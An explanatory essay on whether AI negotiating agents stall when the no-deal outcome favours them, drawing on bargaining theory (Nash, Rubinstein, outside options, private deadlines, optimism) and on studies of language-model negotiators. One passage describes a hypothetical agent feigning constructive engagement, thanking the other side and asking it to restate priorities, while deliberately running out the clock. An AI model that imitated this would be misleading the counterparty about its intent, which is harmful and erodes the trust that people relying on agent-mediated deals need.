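# Stalling by AI Negotiators When the Default Outcome Favours Them

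## What is a default outcome, and what counts as stalling?

The default outcome of a negotiation is what happens, under a rule both sides know, if they don't reach an agreement. For example, an old labour contract may stay in force until the union and the employer sign a new one, or a regulator may set a price that two companies could not agree on. The parties can compare the current offer with the default, and a party that likes the default well enough has a reason to delay. Human negotiators know this tactic well, but it is much less clear whether AI negotiators also learn it from their training or instructions.

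Suppose two AI agents, A and B, have ten rounds to divide 100 points. In each round, one of them proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. If they have not agreed by the end of round ten, A receives 40 points, B receives 10, and nobody receives the other 50. Both agents know these rules from the start, and points keep their full value no matter when the agents receive them.

Bargaining theorists write the two default payoffs as a pair, (40, 10), called the disagreement point. A should refuse any deal that gives it less than 40, and B should refuse any deal that gives it less than 10. These numbers are their reservation values. Since B must keep at least 10, A can get at most 90. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to the default if it gives A more than 40 but less than 90 points, a range known as the zone of possible agreement. The default favours A, who gets four times as much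 as B if they reach no deal. The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known answer to the question of where in the zone the two should settle.

Research on language models uses the same ideas under slightly different names. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models on realistic negotiation scenarios, works with the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". For party *i* it is the highest value that *i* can get from any option outside the negotiation:

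b_i = sup { u_i(ω) : ω is an outside option }

Here u_i(ω) is what option ω is worth to party *i*, and "sup" (supremum) means, roughly, the largest such value. A party should not accept an agreement worth less to it than b_i, and the zone of possible agreement holds the outcomes that strictly improve on every party's BATNA without crossing anyone's deal-breakers. In the 100-point example, b_A is 40 and b_B is 10. But the formula has no term for time, so b_A is 40 whether A can collect that payoff now or only after round ten, a difference that is crucial for stalling.

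### Defaults and outside options

The example changes if A can quit in any round and take 40 points immediately, perhaps because another partner has an offer ready. The 40 is then an outside option, an alternative that one side can take at any time by leaving. If A wants the 40, it should leave in round one, because staying would only delay it. If payoffs lost 5 per cent of their value with each round (a discount factor of 0.95), 40 points that arrived ten rounds late would be worth only about 24. A might still stay to try for more than 40.

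Under the original rule, A cannot leave the negotiation. It receives the 40 only when time runs out, so to get it, A must go ten rounds without accepting an offer.

Economists were slow to distinguish these two cases. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) complained that bargaining models had often naively treated outside options as disagreement payoffs. They predicted that an outside option has no effect on the final deal unless the bargainer would really take it. If A can expect 50 points from B anyway, A's threat to leave and take 40 is not credible. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

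Experiments on AI need to be read with the same care. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) has two language models play a hiring manager and a job candidate, who bargain over issues such as salary, signing bonus and start date. An episode ends when one of them accepts a proposal or takes its BATNA, or when the time or turns run out. Because an agent that prefers its BATNA to anything on offer can simply take it, a long episode is poor evidence that the agent was waiting for its BATNA.

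An agent with a good alternative should just leave, unless open quitting is forbidden or would hurt it. *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) studies this exception in an experiment. Over one week, 38 students negotiated online in three 20-minute sessions, as either a high-tech company or a government agency. The company wanted a permit and a grant of up to $400 million to expand its plant; the agency wanted to pay less and to make the company hire local workers. Some of the company negotiators also learned that the agency's official would soon retire and that the successor would be easier to deal with. Their payoffs rewarded them for reaching no agreement, but if the agency lost patience and gave the permit to a competitor, the company got its worst result. These negotiators therefore had to keep talking without signing or being seen to refuse.

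Only two of the nine negotiations in this group ended in agreement, compared with nine of ten where the company had no such motive. The company was not waiting for a default outcome as defined above, because the agency did not know what would happen if the talks failed. The study still shows why a party might take part in talks it hopes will fail.

### Three ways to reach no deal

Stalling means deliberately prolonging talks without moving towards a deal. Slow talks are not necessarily stalling, since two agents trading concessions over several issues may need all ten rounds. Agents that stall can have two quite different aims.

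A negotiator may delay agreement to get a better deal, which is called holding out. If the defaults are 40 points for A and 10 for B, A might ask for 85 points in every round, expecting B to accept 15 at the last moment rather than fall back on 10. Holding out sometimes fails, for example because B has lost count of the rounds or refuses lopsided divisions on principle, and then both sides get a default that neither wanted.

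The other aim is to reach the default itself. A might ask for 95 points, which B has to refuse because the remaining 5 is less than the 10 it gets by default. A might then thank B for a constructive exchange, ask B to restate its priorities, and keep waiting for the default in this way until round ten has passed. This is slightly odd in the example, since every deal inside the zone gives A more than 40. It makes sense if A expects B never to offer more than 40, or if A prefers a certain 40 to an uncertain 60. It could also be a mistake that A learned in training.

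Now suppose that the defaults are 75 for A and 30 for B. These add up to 105, but there are only 100 points to divide, so any deal leaves at least one agent worse off than it would be without one. In general, a zone of possible agreement exists only if the two defaults add up to less than the total. No deal is the correct result here, and neither agent has stalled. They may still use up all ten rounds if each is told only its own default and has to discover the other's by making offers.

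A log that stores only the result and the number of rounds will have the same entry, "no deal, ten rounds", for all of these cases. An experimenter who also knows the size of the defaults can identify the case in which no acceptable deal existed, but can't tell a failed attempt at holding out from a successful wait for the default, because A receives 40 and B receives 10 either way. These two cases differ in what A would have accepted, which only further tests can reveal.

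Current measurements can only partly identify stalling. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of language models that bargain in a simulated supply chain, records the agreement rate and the number of rounds separately, and computes how much of the possible gain remains with and without a charge for delay. Its theoretical benchmark predicts agreement within two rounds whenever there are gains from trade. A pair of agents that had gains to share but talked for ten rounds would clearly exceed that benchmark, but these measurements would not show why.

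Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, classify impasses between human negotiators by who benefits: an impasse is "wanted" if both sides do, "forced" if one does, and "unwanted" if neither does. They stress that one party may prefer an impasse even where a zone of possible agreement exists. Successfully waiting for the default produces a forced impasse, while a failed attempt at holding out produces an unwanted one. When the researchers asked people about their most recent negotiation that ended without agreement, 17 per cent of the impasses were wanted, 39 per cent forced and 44 per cent unwanted. These are recollections, and a forced impasse need not involve delay, so the 39 per cent does not estimate how often people stall, though it does suggest that impasses benefiting only one side are common.

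Schweinsberg and his co-authors also found that the standard teaching exercises push people towards agreement. In more than 175 exercises, they counted 3,055 uses of words for agreement and only 232 of words for impasse. Researchers often use the same kind of exercise in experiments, and some tests of language models, including the one with the hiring manager and the candidate, adapt existing case studies. So stalling may appear rarer in these tests than it would be elsewhere.

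### Two kinds of AI negotiator

Automated negotiators existed long before language models. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings introduced "negotiation decision functions" in 1998. These are formulas that calculate the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. A programmer wrote the formula, so anyone could read it to find out whether the agent would delay until the deadline. The two kinds of negotiator that matter most today can't be checked this way.

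A reinforcement-learning negotiator plays many practice negotiations and receives a numerical reward for each outcome. Training makes the moves that led to higher rewards more likely. The designer has to decide what reward the agent receives when a negotiation ends without agreement. If this no-deal reward is set at 40 for A, training takes A's favourable default into account, but if it is zero for every failure, A learns as though the default were worth nothing, whatever the rules of the real negotiation.

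Research on automated trading shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its reward. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained trading agents in the same environment with different reward functions, which produced arbitrageurs, manipulators and herd-followers. The manipulators caused the fewest but longest episodes of market stress, while the herd-followers caused the most but shortest. These agents traded and did not negotiate, so the result is not direct evidence about stalling.

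A prompted language-model negotiator is a general-purpose text model, such as Anthropic's Claude, that receives written instructions and then bargains in ordinary language. The instructions might give its role, the value of each outcome and the number of rounds. It needs no training for the particular negotiation. If it stalls, the behaviour comes from the instructions, its earlier training or its own reasoning about the deadline. The distinction between prompted negotiators and those trained with reinforcement learning is not sharp, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

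### Agents that bargain for people

Some people have already handed real bargaining over to agents of the second kind. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a pilot experiment among the company's staff, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent received its own instructions based on those answers. The agents then haggled with one another on the company's Slack and closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to the employees for approval. The employees afterwards exchanged the goods.

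This market gave the agents little reason to stall, since they could turn to another listing if talks weren't progressing. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis allowed for the sellers' higher asking prices, but the choice of model did affect prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Neither experiment set out to study delay, but if the same holds for it, an agent may still delay after its owner tells it not to.

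The second finding is that people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not notice. The experiment by Glozman and his co-authors similarly found no sign that students who faced a stalling company knew it was stalling. On a five-point scale, they rated how much their partner had stalled for time at 3.44 on average, compared with 3.00 among students with sincere partners. With only about nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

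Delay may also matter less to an agent than to a person. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studied two pressures on bargainers to settle: they prefer to have the money sooner, and they fear that the talks will break down. People are already impatient, but a trained agent prefers an early deal only to the extent that its reward favours one, and an extra round of messages takes it almost no effort.

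Delay still hurts the people the agents represent. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes a student project for iTradeNetwork, a platform for wholesale trade in perishable food, where produce loses days of freshness while brokers arrange a sale by telephone. The students' agents should make such sales faster. But the default outcome gets worse every day for a seller of ripe fruit and not for a buyer with full shelves, so a buyer's agent that had learned to wait would be in a strong position.

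## How much should a favourable default be worth in a deal?

A party with a good default can ask for better terms instead of waiting for the default to take effect, because the other side also knows what will happen if the talks fail. Economists have worked out how much better those terms should be, and in their simplest models the party gets them without delay. If two well-informed agents still talk until the deadline, one of the models' assumptions probably does not hold.

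### Nash's division

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what the chance to bargain is worth to two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. His answer is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. In the example with 100 points, where A gets 40 by default and B gets 10, the rule is to

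maximise (x_A − 40)(x_B − 10), subject to x_A + x_B = 100

where x_A and x_B are the points that each side receives. The two gains add up to 50, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So each side gains 25, which gives A 65 points and B 35. The product is then 625, compared with only 400 for an even split.

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The two sides should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. If they would choose some deal from a long list, they should still choose it after other deals drop off the list. The chosen deal should not depend on the scale each side uses to measure its satisfaction.

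We can show why these conditions lead to the product by choosing the two scales so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that total more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the (1, 1) deal would have a product above the maximum of 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the gains never total more than 2. The conditions select (1, 1) from this larger set. Removing the extra deals does not change the choice, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

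The gains in points are equal only because A and B can pass points to each other one for one. Nash also worked through an example of barter, in which Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales Nash made up for them, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. This does not mean that Bill did better, since the two scales have no common unit.

Attitudes to risk also affect the result. If B is risk-averse, with satisfaction that grows as the square root of its points, Nash's rule gives it about 32 points instead of 35. An agent trained to maximise its average score is not risk-averse, which should help it slightly against a cautious opponent.

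When points are transferable and both sides value them at face value, the rule amounts to splitting the difference. Each side takes its default, d_A or d_B, plus half of what is left:

x_A = d_A + (100 − d_A − d_B) / 2

Every point added to A's default adds half a point to A's share, and so does every point taken off B's default. If A's default rises from 40 to 60, its share rises from 65 to 75, and a default of 80 gives it 85. A's gain from reaching a deal falls from 25 points to 15 and then to 5, so A loses less each time if the negotiation fails.

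### Working back from the deadline

Nash's rule has no rounds, so it cannot show whether A and B settle early or late. To study timing, we can have them take turns making offers over the ten rounds, with points keeping their full value. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out what a rational player would do in the last round, use that result to solve the round before it, and continue back to the start.

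If A makes the offer in round ten, B can accept it or fall back on 10 points. B should accept anything from 10 up, so A asks for 90. B proposes in round nine, but A will refuse anything below the 90 it can get by waiting, so B still cannot get more than 10. The same reasoning applies in every earlier round, so the division is 90 to 10. If B makes the last offer instead, A should accept anything from 40 up. B then offers 40 and keeps 60, and the same division holds in every earlier round.

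The right to make the last offer is thus worth 50 points to A. Only the default of the party receiving the last offer affects the outcome. When A makes that offer, it gets 90 whether its own default is 0 or 80, because B's weak default limits what B can refuse. If a coin toss before round ten decided who made the last offer, A could expect 65, the average of 90 and 40, which is also what it gets in Nash's solution.

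A and B can sign either deal in round one, since neither would gain anything from nine more rounds, but they don't have to. In *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on microeconomic theory, Osborne (2018) solves a two-round game in which delay doesn't reduce either player's payoff. Rational play determines the payoffs but not when the players agree, because the player with the last offer does equally well by accepting those terms in the first round or waiting to propose them in the second.

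Any loss from delay, however small, breaks this tie. Suppose all payoffs, including the defaults, lose 1 per cent of their value each round, and A makes the last offer. In round nine, the 90 points A expects a round later are worth 89.1. B can offer A 89.1 and keep 10.9, which is better for B than waiting for 10. Both sides now do best to settle as early as possible. Working back to round one, where B makes the opening offer, gives A about 86 points and B about 14.

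Because of the tie, two AI negotiators whose reward does not favour an early deal may both have played perfectly even if they reach a 90–10 deal only in the last round. An experimenter who wants to treat late agreement as a mistake has to make delay reduce the payoffs.

### Bargaining without a last round

Many negotiations have no fixed last round. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed alternating offers that can go on for ever, with both sides discounting later payoffs. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys his result and its many variants.

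Backward induction has nowhere to start in this game, but the game looks the same every time a given player proposes. Let x be the proposer's share of the 100 points, and let both players have the discount factor δ. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps the rest:

x = 100 − δx, so x = 100 / (1 + δ)

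The players agree on the first offer. With a discount factor of 0.95, it gives the proposer 51.3 points and the other side 48.7. Rubinstein proved that this is the only result if threats have to be credible, meaning that a player would want to carry them out when the time came. As the players become more patient, the division approaches 50–50.

The split becomes much less equal if one side is more patient than the other. If A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.95, A gets about 84 points when it makes the first offer. A therefore benefits from its patience without having to wait, much as it benefited from its default in the ten-round game.

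### A default that may strike and an option to quit

In Rubinstein's game, endless disagreement leaves both sides with nothing, so the defaults of 40 and 10 do not yet affect the outcome. Binmore and colleagues, in their 1986 paper on applying Nash's solution, compared this game with one where the players do not mind waiting but fear that the talks will break down. In the second game, each refusal carries a small chance that an outside event ends the negotiation. In the example, A would then receive 40 points and B 10.

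A breakdown would hurt B more, so A can refuse offers more safely. With a 10 per cent chance of breakdown after each refusal, Osborne's formulas give A 66.3 points if it makes the first offer and 63.7 if B does. As that chance shrinks towards zero, both figures approach 65, which is A's share under Nash's division. A's default therefore raises its share, although A almost certainly never receives the default itself.

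If A can get the 40 points only by quitting, its default has no such effect. Two very patient players without outside options would divide the points 50–50, so B can ignore a threat to leave for 40, and A still gets 50. If the option is worth 60, A would leave rather than accept 50, so B has to offer 60 but no more, and keeps 40. Economists call this the outside option principle, and Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested it experimentally.

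The table shows A's share under each set of rules if both players are very patient and B's default is 10.

| A's default | Talks may break down at random | A makes the last of ten offers | B makes the last of ten offers | A can quit to take its default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 65 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 75 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 85 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

An alternative worth 40 points should therefore get A anywhere from 40 to 90 points in a deal, depending on how and when A can collect the 40. A language model that settles for 50 when it could have quit for 40 has not necessarily bargained badly. But 50 would be a poor result if the talks could break down at random, because the model should then have got about 65.

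According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, economists who model wage negotiations commonly ignore this difference and put the value of quitting straight into Nash's formula. The survey separates the payoffs from quitting, from a random breakdown and from talks that never end. If the players are impatient and also fear a breakdown, the number that belongs in Nash's formula for player *i* is

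q_i = λb_i / (λ + ρ_i)

where b_i is the player's breakdown payoff, λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρ_i is the rate at which the player discounts the future. When the two rates are equal, the defaults of 40 and 10 count as only 20 and 5, and A's share drops from 65 to 57.5. An impatient player therefore gets less out of a default that will probably take a long time to arrive.

The outside option principle also depends on when a player may leave. It holds if A can quit only after refusing an offer from B, because B then always has a last chance to keep A from leaving. If A can quit as soon as B refuses A's offer, A can present the offer as final. The game then has several equilibria, some in which B believes the threat and some in which it does not. The survey associates this second case with fast deals over the telephone. Software agents that can close a session at any moment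 may be closer to it than to face-to-face bargaining.

### When the default is already one side's favourite

So far A and B could always adjust the division until both preferred it to the default, but some choices do not allow this. Suppose they share an old software system, can replace it only if both agree, and cannot pay each other. The old system is worth 40 points to A and 10 to B, while a new one would be worth 30 to A and 80 to B.

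The new system would raise the total from 50 points to 110, but A would lose 10 by agreeing to it. If payments were possible, under Nash's rule they would install it and B would pay A 40 points, leaving A with 70 and B with 40. Without payments, no agreement gives A more than the default does. A can keep the default by not agreeing before the deadline, which doesn't require bluffing or predicting B's next move. Refusing openly would work just as well, unless it damaged A's reputation or broke a duty to negotiate.

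Choices of this kind are common in politics, where voters can rarely pay one another for their support. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a public budget that voters can only accept or reject by majority. If they reject it, a status quo set by law takes effect. The official, called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget that can pass. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are above or below it.

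In a simple version, one voter's preferences decide the result. This voter wants a budget of $60 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the status quo is $40 million, the voter will accept anything up to $80 million, so the setter proposes $80 million. If the status quo is zero, the setter can get $120 million. The default that looks more frugal leads to higher spending because the voter will accept a larger budget to avoid it. For this reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that "zero-base budgeting", under which a public agency must justify its whole budget from nothing, could make agencies more powerful.

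In Oregon, school boards could raise a certain amount without asking the voters. That amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, and it grew by 6 per cent a year. Romer and Rosenthal also predicted from their model that districts with a low base, many of which had a legal fallback of zero, would spend more than otherwise similar districts. They were still developing a test of this prediction when they published the model.

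The result most relevant to stalling applies when the setter already likes the status quo. If the status quo is $70 million, no larger budget can pass. The deciding voter would prefer $60 million, but the setter has no reason to propose a cut, and nobody else can propose one. The model has only one vote, so it contains no delay. In a longer negotiation, though, a party with this much control over the agenda could keep a favourable default in place without having to refuse an offer.

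### Assumptions that keep rational parties from delaying

Private information, like indivisible choices, can make the prediction of early agreement fail, because the models above assume that both sides know each other's payoffs. If B cannot tell whether A's default is worth 40 or 70, A may have to refuse good offers to prove that its default is worth 70. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that, when information is private, a seller who can break off the talks and sell elsewhere may even do worse than one who cannot.

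The form of the cost of delay also matters. Rubinstein's players lose a percentage of the deal in each round, but an AI agent may instead face a fixed fee for every message, whatever the size of the deal. Binmore and colleagues report in their survey that with fixed costs, if A opens the bargaining and its cost per round is even slightly lower than B's, A gets all 100 points. If the two costs are equal and each is less than a third of the total, the game has many equilibria, and in some of them the players refuse offers before they agree. These delays can persist even when the rounds become very short.

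Rubinstein's result also requires that offers can vary finely. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. According to the survey, this is usually not a problem in practice. It could be one for language models that bargain in whole points and barely discount the future, since they can no longer use the theory to predict the division, and each may wait for the other to give way. With three players, the theory also doesn't predict a single division, even if offers can vary as finely as the players like.

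In Rubinstein's game the parties also receive nothing while they talk, whereas a union and an employer affect each other's income every day until they sign. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* models a union that decides in each period whether to strike. In some equilibria it strikes for several periods before the two sides agree, even though both are rational and fully informed. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* treats disagreement more generally, as a game that the parties keep playing until they sign. Some of these games, however, have a unique equilibrium in which the parties agree immediately.

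The old contract often continues during the talks. Cramton and Tracy (1992) point out that American unions frequently keep working under an expired contract while they negotiate, which labour economists call a "holdout". A party that likes the old terms then receives its default every day, without waiting for a deadline. In Cramton and Tracy's model, unions are more likely to strike after a fall in real wages, when the old contract is worth less to their members.

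Finally, the models assume that nobody can make a binding promise to refuse. If A could commit to rejecting anything below 85 points, B would do best to accept 15. People find such commitments hard to make, because everyone can see that they would rather back down than lose the deal. A program might commit more easily if its owner cannot change its minimum during the talks. But if B's owner had also set a minimum, of 30 points, the two programs would exchange offers until round ten and end up with the default, although both owners would have preferred many other deals.

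## Why would rational negotiators wait when both could gain from an early deal?

In the ten-round game, A and B know when the talks end, who makes the last offer and what each of them gets without a deal. Their messages arrive instantly. Rational agents in this position can settle in round one. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time and found that equally rational agents may then put off a good deal for a long time, sometimes until it is too late to make one.

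### Deadlines that only one side knows

A negotiator often has a private deadline, such as the day a factory runs out of parts. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) analysed automated agents that had firm, private deadlines and could make and accept offers at any moment. They found only one equilibrium outcome, in which both agents wait until the first deadline and the agent facing it then concedes everything.

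A small example shows why rational negotiators don't just agree to an even split. A and B have 100 points to divide and get nothing without a deal. A's deadline is the end of day 2 or day 6, and B's is the end of day 4 or day 8. Each agent's two possible dates are equally likely, and each agent knows only its own deadline. The points keep their full value over time. If both agents wait, the one with the later deadline gets all 100 points.

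Suppose A proposes an even split on day 1. If B has until day 8, it will refuse, because it can outlast A whatever A's deadline is. So B could accept only if its deadline is day 4. But if A has until day 6, it can outlast that B and take everything, so it has no reason to offer half. A would therefore make the offer only if its own deadline were day 2. B can work this out, so even with a day 4 deadline it will refuse and collect 100 points on day 2.

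The same reasoning rules out any other division, since only an agent in a hurry would propose one. Sandholm and Vulkan add that an agent whose offer is accepted would learn that it could have got more by waiting.

If A and B have their usual defaults of 40 and 10, and both know this, they compete only for the 50 points above those defaults. A still gets 40 if it has to concede, so a good default leaves an agent better off when it loses. But the default itself never takes effect, because the agents always reach a deal at the first deadline.

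Even impatient agents would usually have reason to wait, because according to Sandholm and Vulkan, an agent's discount factor and attitude to risk make no difference to its payoff in most cases. The argument is more vulnerable in its assumptions that neither side can extend its deadline or prove it to the other, and that the agents agree on how likely each deadline is. Two agents that had learned from different opponents might not agree on this. The total concession at the end also depends on the agents being free to make offers in any order. If the agent about to leave could make one final offer that the other had no time to answer, it could keep nearly everything, as A did with the last offer in the ten-round game.

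### Messages that may arrive too late

The right to make the last offer is a reason to wait. Suppose it is A's turn, A loses nothing by waiting, and B cannot say anything until A makes an offer. A should then stay silent until the last second and give B an ultimatum. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, modelled what happens when A cannot time its offer so precisely because every offer takes a random time to reach the other side.

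Suppose the deadline is noon, both defaults are zero, and a message takes between zero and ten minutes to arrive, with every delay equally likely. An offer that A sends at 11.30 will arrive well before noon, but it gives B time to wait. An offer sent at 11.59 will probably arrive too late. A can send its offer as late as 11.50 and be certain that it will arrive in time, but an offer sent at 11.52 has a 20 per cent chance of missing the deadline.

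If the offer reaches B at 11.55, B's reply has an even chance of getting back to A before noon. B can therefore expect at most 50 points from refusing, and should accept an offer of 50 or more. At 11.58 it should accept 20. But A has to choose its terms before it knows how long the message will take. An offer of 20 points meant for 11.58 may arrive at 11.53, when B may do better by refusing. Each refusal leaves less time to agree, and some pairs reach noon without a deal.

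In the equilibrium of Ma and Manove's full model, the players delay at first, then make and reject offers, and agree late if they agree at all. They sometimes miss the deadline. Neither player can be sure of making the last offer, so the expected division is close to even, unlike in Sandholm and Vulkan's model, where one player concedes everything.

The explanation requires that negotiators lose little or nothing by waiting, and that offers take long enough to arrive for the delay to matter. Software delivers a message in a fraction of a second, and an experiment that counts rounds instead of minutes has no delivery delay. An earlier version of the model, *Bargaining with Deadliness and Random Delays* (1990), also made the time needed to consider an offer random. That version is closer to a language model bargaining against a real clock, since the model can take an unpredictable time to write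 its replies.

### Two sides that both expect the stronger hand

Suppose instead that a draw just before round ten decides whether A or B makes the last offer. With the usual defaults, A gets 90 points if it wins the draw and 40 if it loses. Each agent believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning. A then expects 77.5 points from waiting and B expects 47.5. Satisfying both in an earlier round would take 125 points, and they have only 100 to divide.

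So they wait, and both know from the start that they will. After the draw they have nothing left to disagree about, and they sign on the winner's terms. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) uses a similar example, in which Ann and Bob divide a dollar, to explain why agreements cluster just before a deadline. This is called the deadline effect, and it occurs, for example, when lawyers settle a case right before trial.

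Economists measure this kind of optimism by adding the two probabilities and subtracting 1, which gives 0.5 for A and B. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, a survey of the field, states how much optimism it takes to cause delay if both sides get nothing without a deal. They refuse to settle *k* rounds before the last one if

y > (1 − δ^k) / δ^k

where y is their optimism about the last round and δ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the cost of waiting. If payoffs lose 1 per cent of their value each round, it is about 0.09 in round one of ten, so A and B wait. At 5 per cent it is 0.59, and they settle immediately. Unlike Ma and Manove's explanation, then, this one works even when delay is expensive. In the extreme case, where each side is certain that it will make the last offer, the wait can consume about half of what they are dividing.

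The delay is also wasteful by the parties' own standards. Yildiz points out that both would often be better off if they agreed to let the next proposer take everything, since each could then make the same optimistic bet on becoming the proposer without waiting for the deadline.

In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz proved that two sides who will remain optimistic for long enough agree at once. When both expect a lot from the future, they have little room for a deal in any particular round, so the right to propose in that round is worth little, and overestimating one's chance of getting it is no reason to wait. Optimism delays agreement only if it concerns a moment when much is at stake, such as the last round before a firm deadline.

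The chance to learn can also make optimistic negotiators wait. In Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), the players learn about their bargaining power as they negotiate, and each expects the evidence to persuade the other. They reach a deal on a date that an observer could have predicted at the start. If they would learn too slowly, they agree immediately.

### What an uncertain deadline changes

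Real deadlines are often vague. A court may take months to announce a decision, and a government about to run out of money can usually find a little more. Simsek and Yildiz (2009), in *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines*, showed that this vagueness can remove the deadline effect entirely. If a negotiator's strength at one moment does not predict their strength at the next, any uncertainty about the deadline leads optimistic negotiators to agree almost immediately, provided they can exchange offers quickly enough. They have no particular moment to wait for because they cannot tell which one will be the last.

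Bargaining power usually lasts for a while. A party that has just won an election will still be strong next week, and if the deadline will probably fall within a short period, each side can hope to be the strong one throughout it. Slight uncertainty about when the deadline will fall therefore leaves the deadline effect in place, but greater uncertainty weakens it.

We can calculate how quickly it weakens with the formulas in Simsek and Yildiz's 2014 paper. In this example, two sides each lose about 5 per cent of the value of a deal each month. Events reset their relative strength every two months on average, and each side expects to have 75 per cent of the bargaining power after a reset. The table shows how long before a given date they stop being willing to settle, depending on when the deadline may fall.

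| When the deadline strikes | How long the two sides hold out before the date |
|---|---|
| Exactly on the date | About 8 months |
| At random after the date, 1 month later on average | Just under 5 months |
| At random after the date, 3 months later on average | About 2 months |
| At random after the date, 8 months later on average | They do not wait |

For this reason, Simsek and Yildiz think soft deadlines may have an advantage, although a soft deadline carries a small risk of arriving before the two sides have signed.

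All of this assumes that negotiators are optimistic. Yildiz's survey cites considerable evidence that people are, some of it from experienced negotiators. Whether AI agents are is less clear. An agent that has played thousands of practice negotiations should know roughly how often it gets the last offer, and two copies of the same agent would have little reason to hold different beliefs about it. A prompted language model has no such record to use in correcting its beliefs.

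### Optimism about the default itself

So far the two sides have disagreed about who will be stronger at the deadline. They may also disagree about what happens after it. A plaintiff and a defendant both know that a judge will decide the case if they don't settle, but each may expect to win. Yildiz gives the condition under which no settlement can satisfy both:

p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) / J

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the plaintiff and the defendant assign to a verdict for the plaintiff, c₁ and c₂ are their legal costs, and J is the award. If the award is $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. A plaintiff who puts the chance at 70 per cent expects to keep $60,000 after costs, while a defendant who puts it at 40 per cent expects to lose $50,000 and will not pay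 more than that to settle. These two go to trial, although whatever the verdict, some settlement would have saved them a combined $20,000 in legal costs.

Vasserman and Yildiz (2019), in *Pretrial Negotiations under Optimism*, added time to this situation and let information about the case arrive before the trial. The parties settle as soon as it arrives. Without it, they may settle immediately, on a particular date before the deadline, at the deadline, or never, depending on how optimistic they are.

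### A negotiator that has lost track of the date

In an organisation that keeps changing its lawyers, the person who receives an offer may not know how many came before it or how close the deadline is. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) models such a party as "absentminded", meaning that it can't tell which round it is in and doesn't remember earlier offers. Being absentminded can be an advantage in the negotiation.

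In the two-round version, A makes all the offers and always knows which round it is. It can make a greedy offer, which gives it 75 points and B 25, or a fair one, which gives each 50. If they reach no deal, both get nothing. If B also knew which round it was, then by backward induction, A would make the greedy offer in round one and B would accept it.

An absentminded B may reasonably refuse a greedy offer even in the last round, because it thinks another round may follow. If the players are patient, the game then has three patterns of equilibrium play, two of which involve no delay. In one of these, A is greedy and B accepts, as before. In the other, A is always fair, because B would refuse an unexpected greedy offer, taking it as a sign that the game was still at an early stage.

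Delay occurs in the third equilibrium. A makes a greedy offer in round one, and B accepts it with a probability of two-thirds. If B refuses, A makes another greedy offer with a probability of 60 per cent and a fair one otherwise. These figures assume that neither side loses points by delaying. B can't tell which round it is in when it receives a greedy offer, but such offers are more common in round one, so it puts the chance of being in round one at five in six. Refusing gives B an average of 30 points in round one and nothing in round two. Its average from refusing is therefore five-sixths of 30, or 25 points, the same as it would get by accepting, so B has no better strategy. A has no better choice in round two either, because a greedy offer gives it a two-thirds chance of 75 points, which is worth the same on average as the certain 50 from a fair offer.

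On average, B gets 26.7 points in this equilibrium, slightly more than the 25 it would get if it knew the date. A gets 66.7 instead of 75. Neither side gets most of the points A loses, because one negotiation in fifteen ends without a deal.

Wittbrodt offers the model as an explanation of last-minute agreements, but it seems to explain delay better than it explains the deadline effect. Two-thirds of the negotiations in this equilibrium end in round one, however many rounds there are. The result also depends on which offers A can make. If A can choose any division and delay has even a small cost, A can always slightly reduce an offer that B would accept, and the equilibria with delay disappear. They can return if the players have to bargain in whole points or whole cents.

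A more basic difficulty in applying the model to software is that B has to reason correctly about its own forgetfulness, and A has to know that B is forgetful. A language model that loses count of the rounds may do neither, and might accept or refuse at random.

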